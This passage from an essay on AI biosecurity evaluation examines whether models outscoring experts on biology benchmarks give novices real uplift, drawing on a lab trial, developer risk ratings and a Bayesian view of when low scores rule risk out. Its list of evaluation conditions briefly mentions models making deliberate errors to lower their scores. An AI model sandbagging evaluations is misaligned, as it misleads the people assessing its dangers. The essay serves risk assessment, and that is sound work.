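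The 153 novices had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, although half came from biological fields. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Only 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

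Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger effect. In a companion survey, they predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would finish. The researchers had planned the trial around completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without them.

They later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, access to language models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is above 1 because people with language models did better on four of the five tasks, even though slightly fewer of them finished the core sequence. The interval is consistent with anything from a success rate about a quarter lower to one more than two and a half times as high.

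Even a precise estimate of uplift would not be enough to set a harm threshold. A 1.4-fold increase raises a 50% success rate to 70%, but a 5% rate only to 7%. Someone would still have to decide which of these increases is acceptable and estimate how many attackers start at each rate.

The trial suggests some reasons why a high benchmark score may not lead to uplift. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show sterile technique better than text. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model.

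These results are good evidence against a general rule that a model which outscores experts will give novices an expert's practical ability, but they don't prove that the models were safe. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.67, so someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial should lower their confidence in a doubling only from 50% to 40%.

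The models also dated from mid-2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. The researchers warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because better interfaces and specialised biology tools could help novices more. They also did not test people who already had laboratory skills, who would be better able to judge the models' suggestions.

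Models have had larger effects on other tasks. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is closer to answering a benchmark question than growing cells is, so it is not surprising that the models helped more with it. The trained attacker in the invented example might need only the protocol.

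### How developers use expert scores

An expert comparison can matter little to a final risk decision. In Reflection AI's assessment, Beam scored 15.5 to 30.9 percentage points above the human expert references on the MBCT, WCB, VCT and HPCT, but the company still rated Beam's biological-weapons risk as "Limited" under its Open Safety Framework.

The rating compares a model with similar models that people can already download, not with experts, so there is no contradiction. It means that, relative to those models, the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threat. Reflection AI based the rating on Beam's scores and refusals, the small uplift trial, an outside evaluation and the practical barriers to misuse, and concluded that Beam's capabilities were within the range of existing open models.

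This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether one more release adds risk, because an attacker who can already download Kimi K3 gains little from a model that is no more useful. But the rating does not show that Beam is below a harm threshold, because Beam could be rated "Limited" even if it and all the comparable models were above that threshold.

The comparison also allows risk to increase in small steps. If each new open model scored three points more than the best one before it, every developer might reasonably call its contribution immaterial, but after ten releases the best score would have risen by 30 points. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with the internet alone. Reflection AI's uplift trial had no internet-only group.

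Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP-Chem, which Reflection AI described as limited capability. Reflection AI had no expert reference for the benchmark. The 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, so Beam was towards the bottom but far above the 25% expected from guessing. Beam's rank can't show whether 62.4% is low enough to be safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also combined expert comparisons with other evidence. An expert baseline is probably less informative for novel biological weapons, which Anthropic tests separately. An average virologist might not be able to design such a weapon, so outscoring that virologist would be weak evidence that a model could.

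As with Beam, outscoring experts on a biology test did not automatically prevent release. OpenAI released gpt-oss even though a copy with extra biology training had scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response. Other open models did about as well on that test.

Uplift trials provide more direct evidence than benchmarks if a developer defines its limit by what people could do with a model's help. But the developer still has to choose which people to test, which task to give them and how much improvement is too much.

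### Expert scores as triggers

A developer can still reasonably treat an expert-level score as a trigger for further study or temporary precautions, without claiming that it marks a harm threshold. Suppose one in ten models that outscore experts would give novices serious help. Calling every such model dangerous would be wrong nine times out of ten, but a 10% chance of serious help could easily justify paying for a laboratory trial or restricting access until the trial is finished.

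One advantage of an expert-level trigger over comparison with other models is that it does not rise as models improve, as long as the experts and questions stay the same. A developer can announce the trigger before testing, which makes an unwelcome score harder to explain away afterwards. The developer should also announce how it will summarise the experts' scores, because the median, the average and the best score could lead to different decisions.

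All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison outscored the experts on the HPCT, so the trigger no longer helps decide which of them to study first. It can still justify precautions for all of them, but developers need to say in advance what those precautions are and what evidence would lift them, or passing the expert score will become routine and have no consequences.

### When a low score can rule a risk out

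A low score can sometimes be more useful than a high one. In medicine, a negative result from a very sensitive test is good evidence that someone does not have a disease, even if positive results are often false alarms. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and a benchmark flags 97% of the dangerous ones but also 40% of the harmless ones. The chance that an unflagged model is dangerous is

(0.20 × 0.03) ÷ (0.20 × 0.03 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 1.2%.

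A flagged model would have only a 38% chance of being dangerous. The benchmark would therefore be much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark's sensitivity. If the benchmark flagged only 72% of dangerous models, the chance that an unflagged model was dangerous would rise to about 10%. Researchers can't measure sensitivity without a set of models known to be dangerous, so they have to argue that any dangerous model would score above the limit. That argument depends on at least five conditions.

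- **The harm requires the tested capability from the model.** A novice who needs virology advice might be stuck with a model that knows no virology. A virologist might need the model only for programming, and a low VCT score would not rule that out. Nor would it rule out help from a model that could look up the missing information.
- **The score reflects what users could get from the model.** Evaluators have to prevent refusals and deliberate errors from lowering it, and give the model the tools that an attacker would have. If the developer plans to publish the weights, evaluators also have to check whether further training restores suppressed knowledge.
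- **The test can detect useful partial knowledge.** Exact-match scoring can put a model that is right about most statements close to zero, and its advice might still help someone who can check it.
- **The limit leaves a margin for error.** A score of 10% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 16%, so it does not establish that the model is below a limit of 12%.
- **Someone has justified the limit independently.** The experts' average is not automatically low enough. In the invented example with a 2% limit, trained attackers became too dangerous at a score of 4%, below even the novices' average.

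The last condition requires some knowledge of where danger begins, but not the exact harm threshold, because a developer only has to defend a score that is safely below it. This is easiest for a narrow claim, such as that a model without web search can't supply a particular kind of virology knowledge to a novice. A filtered model that scores at chance, even after further training on an unrelated subject, could support such a claim well. The leading open models score far too high to support it.
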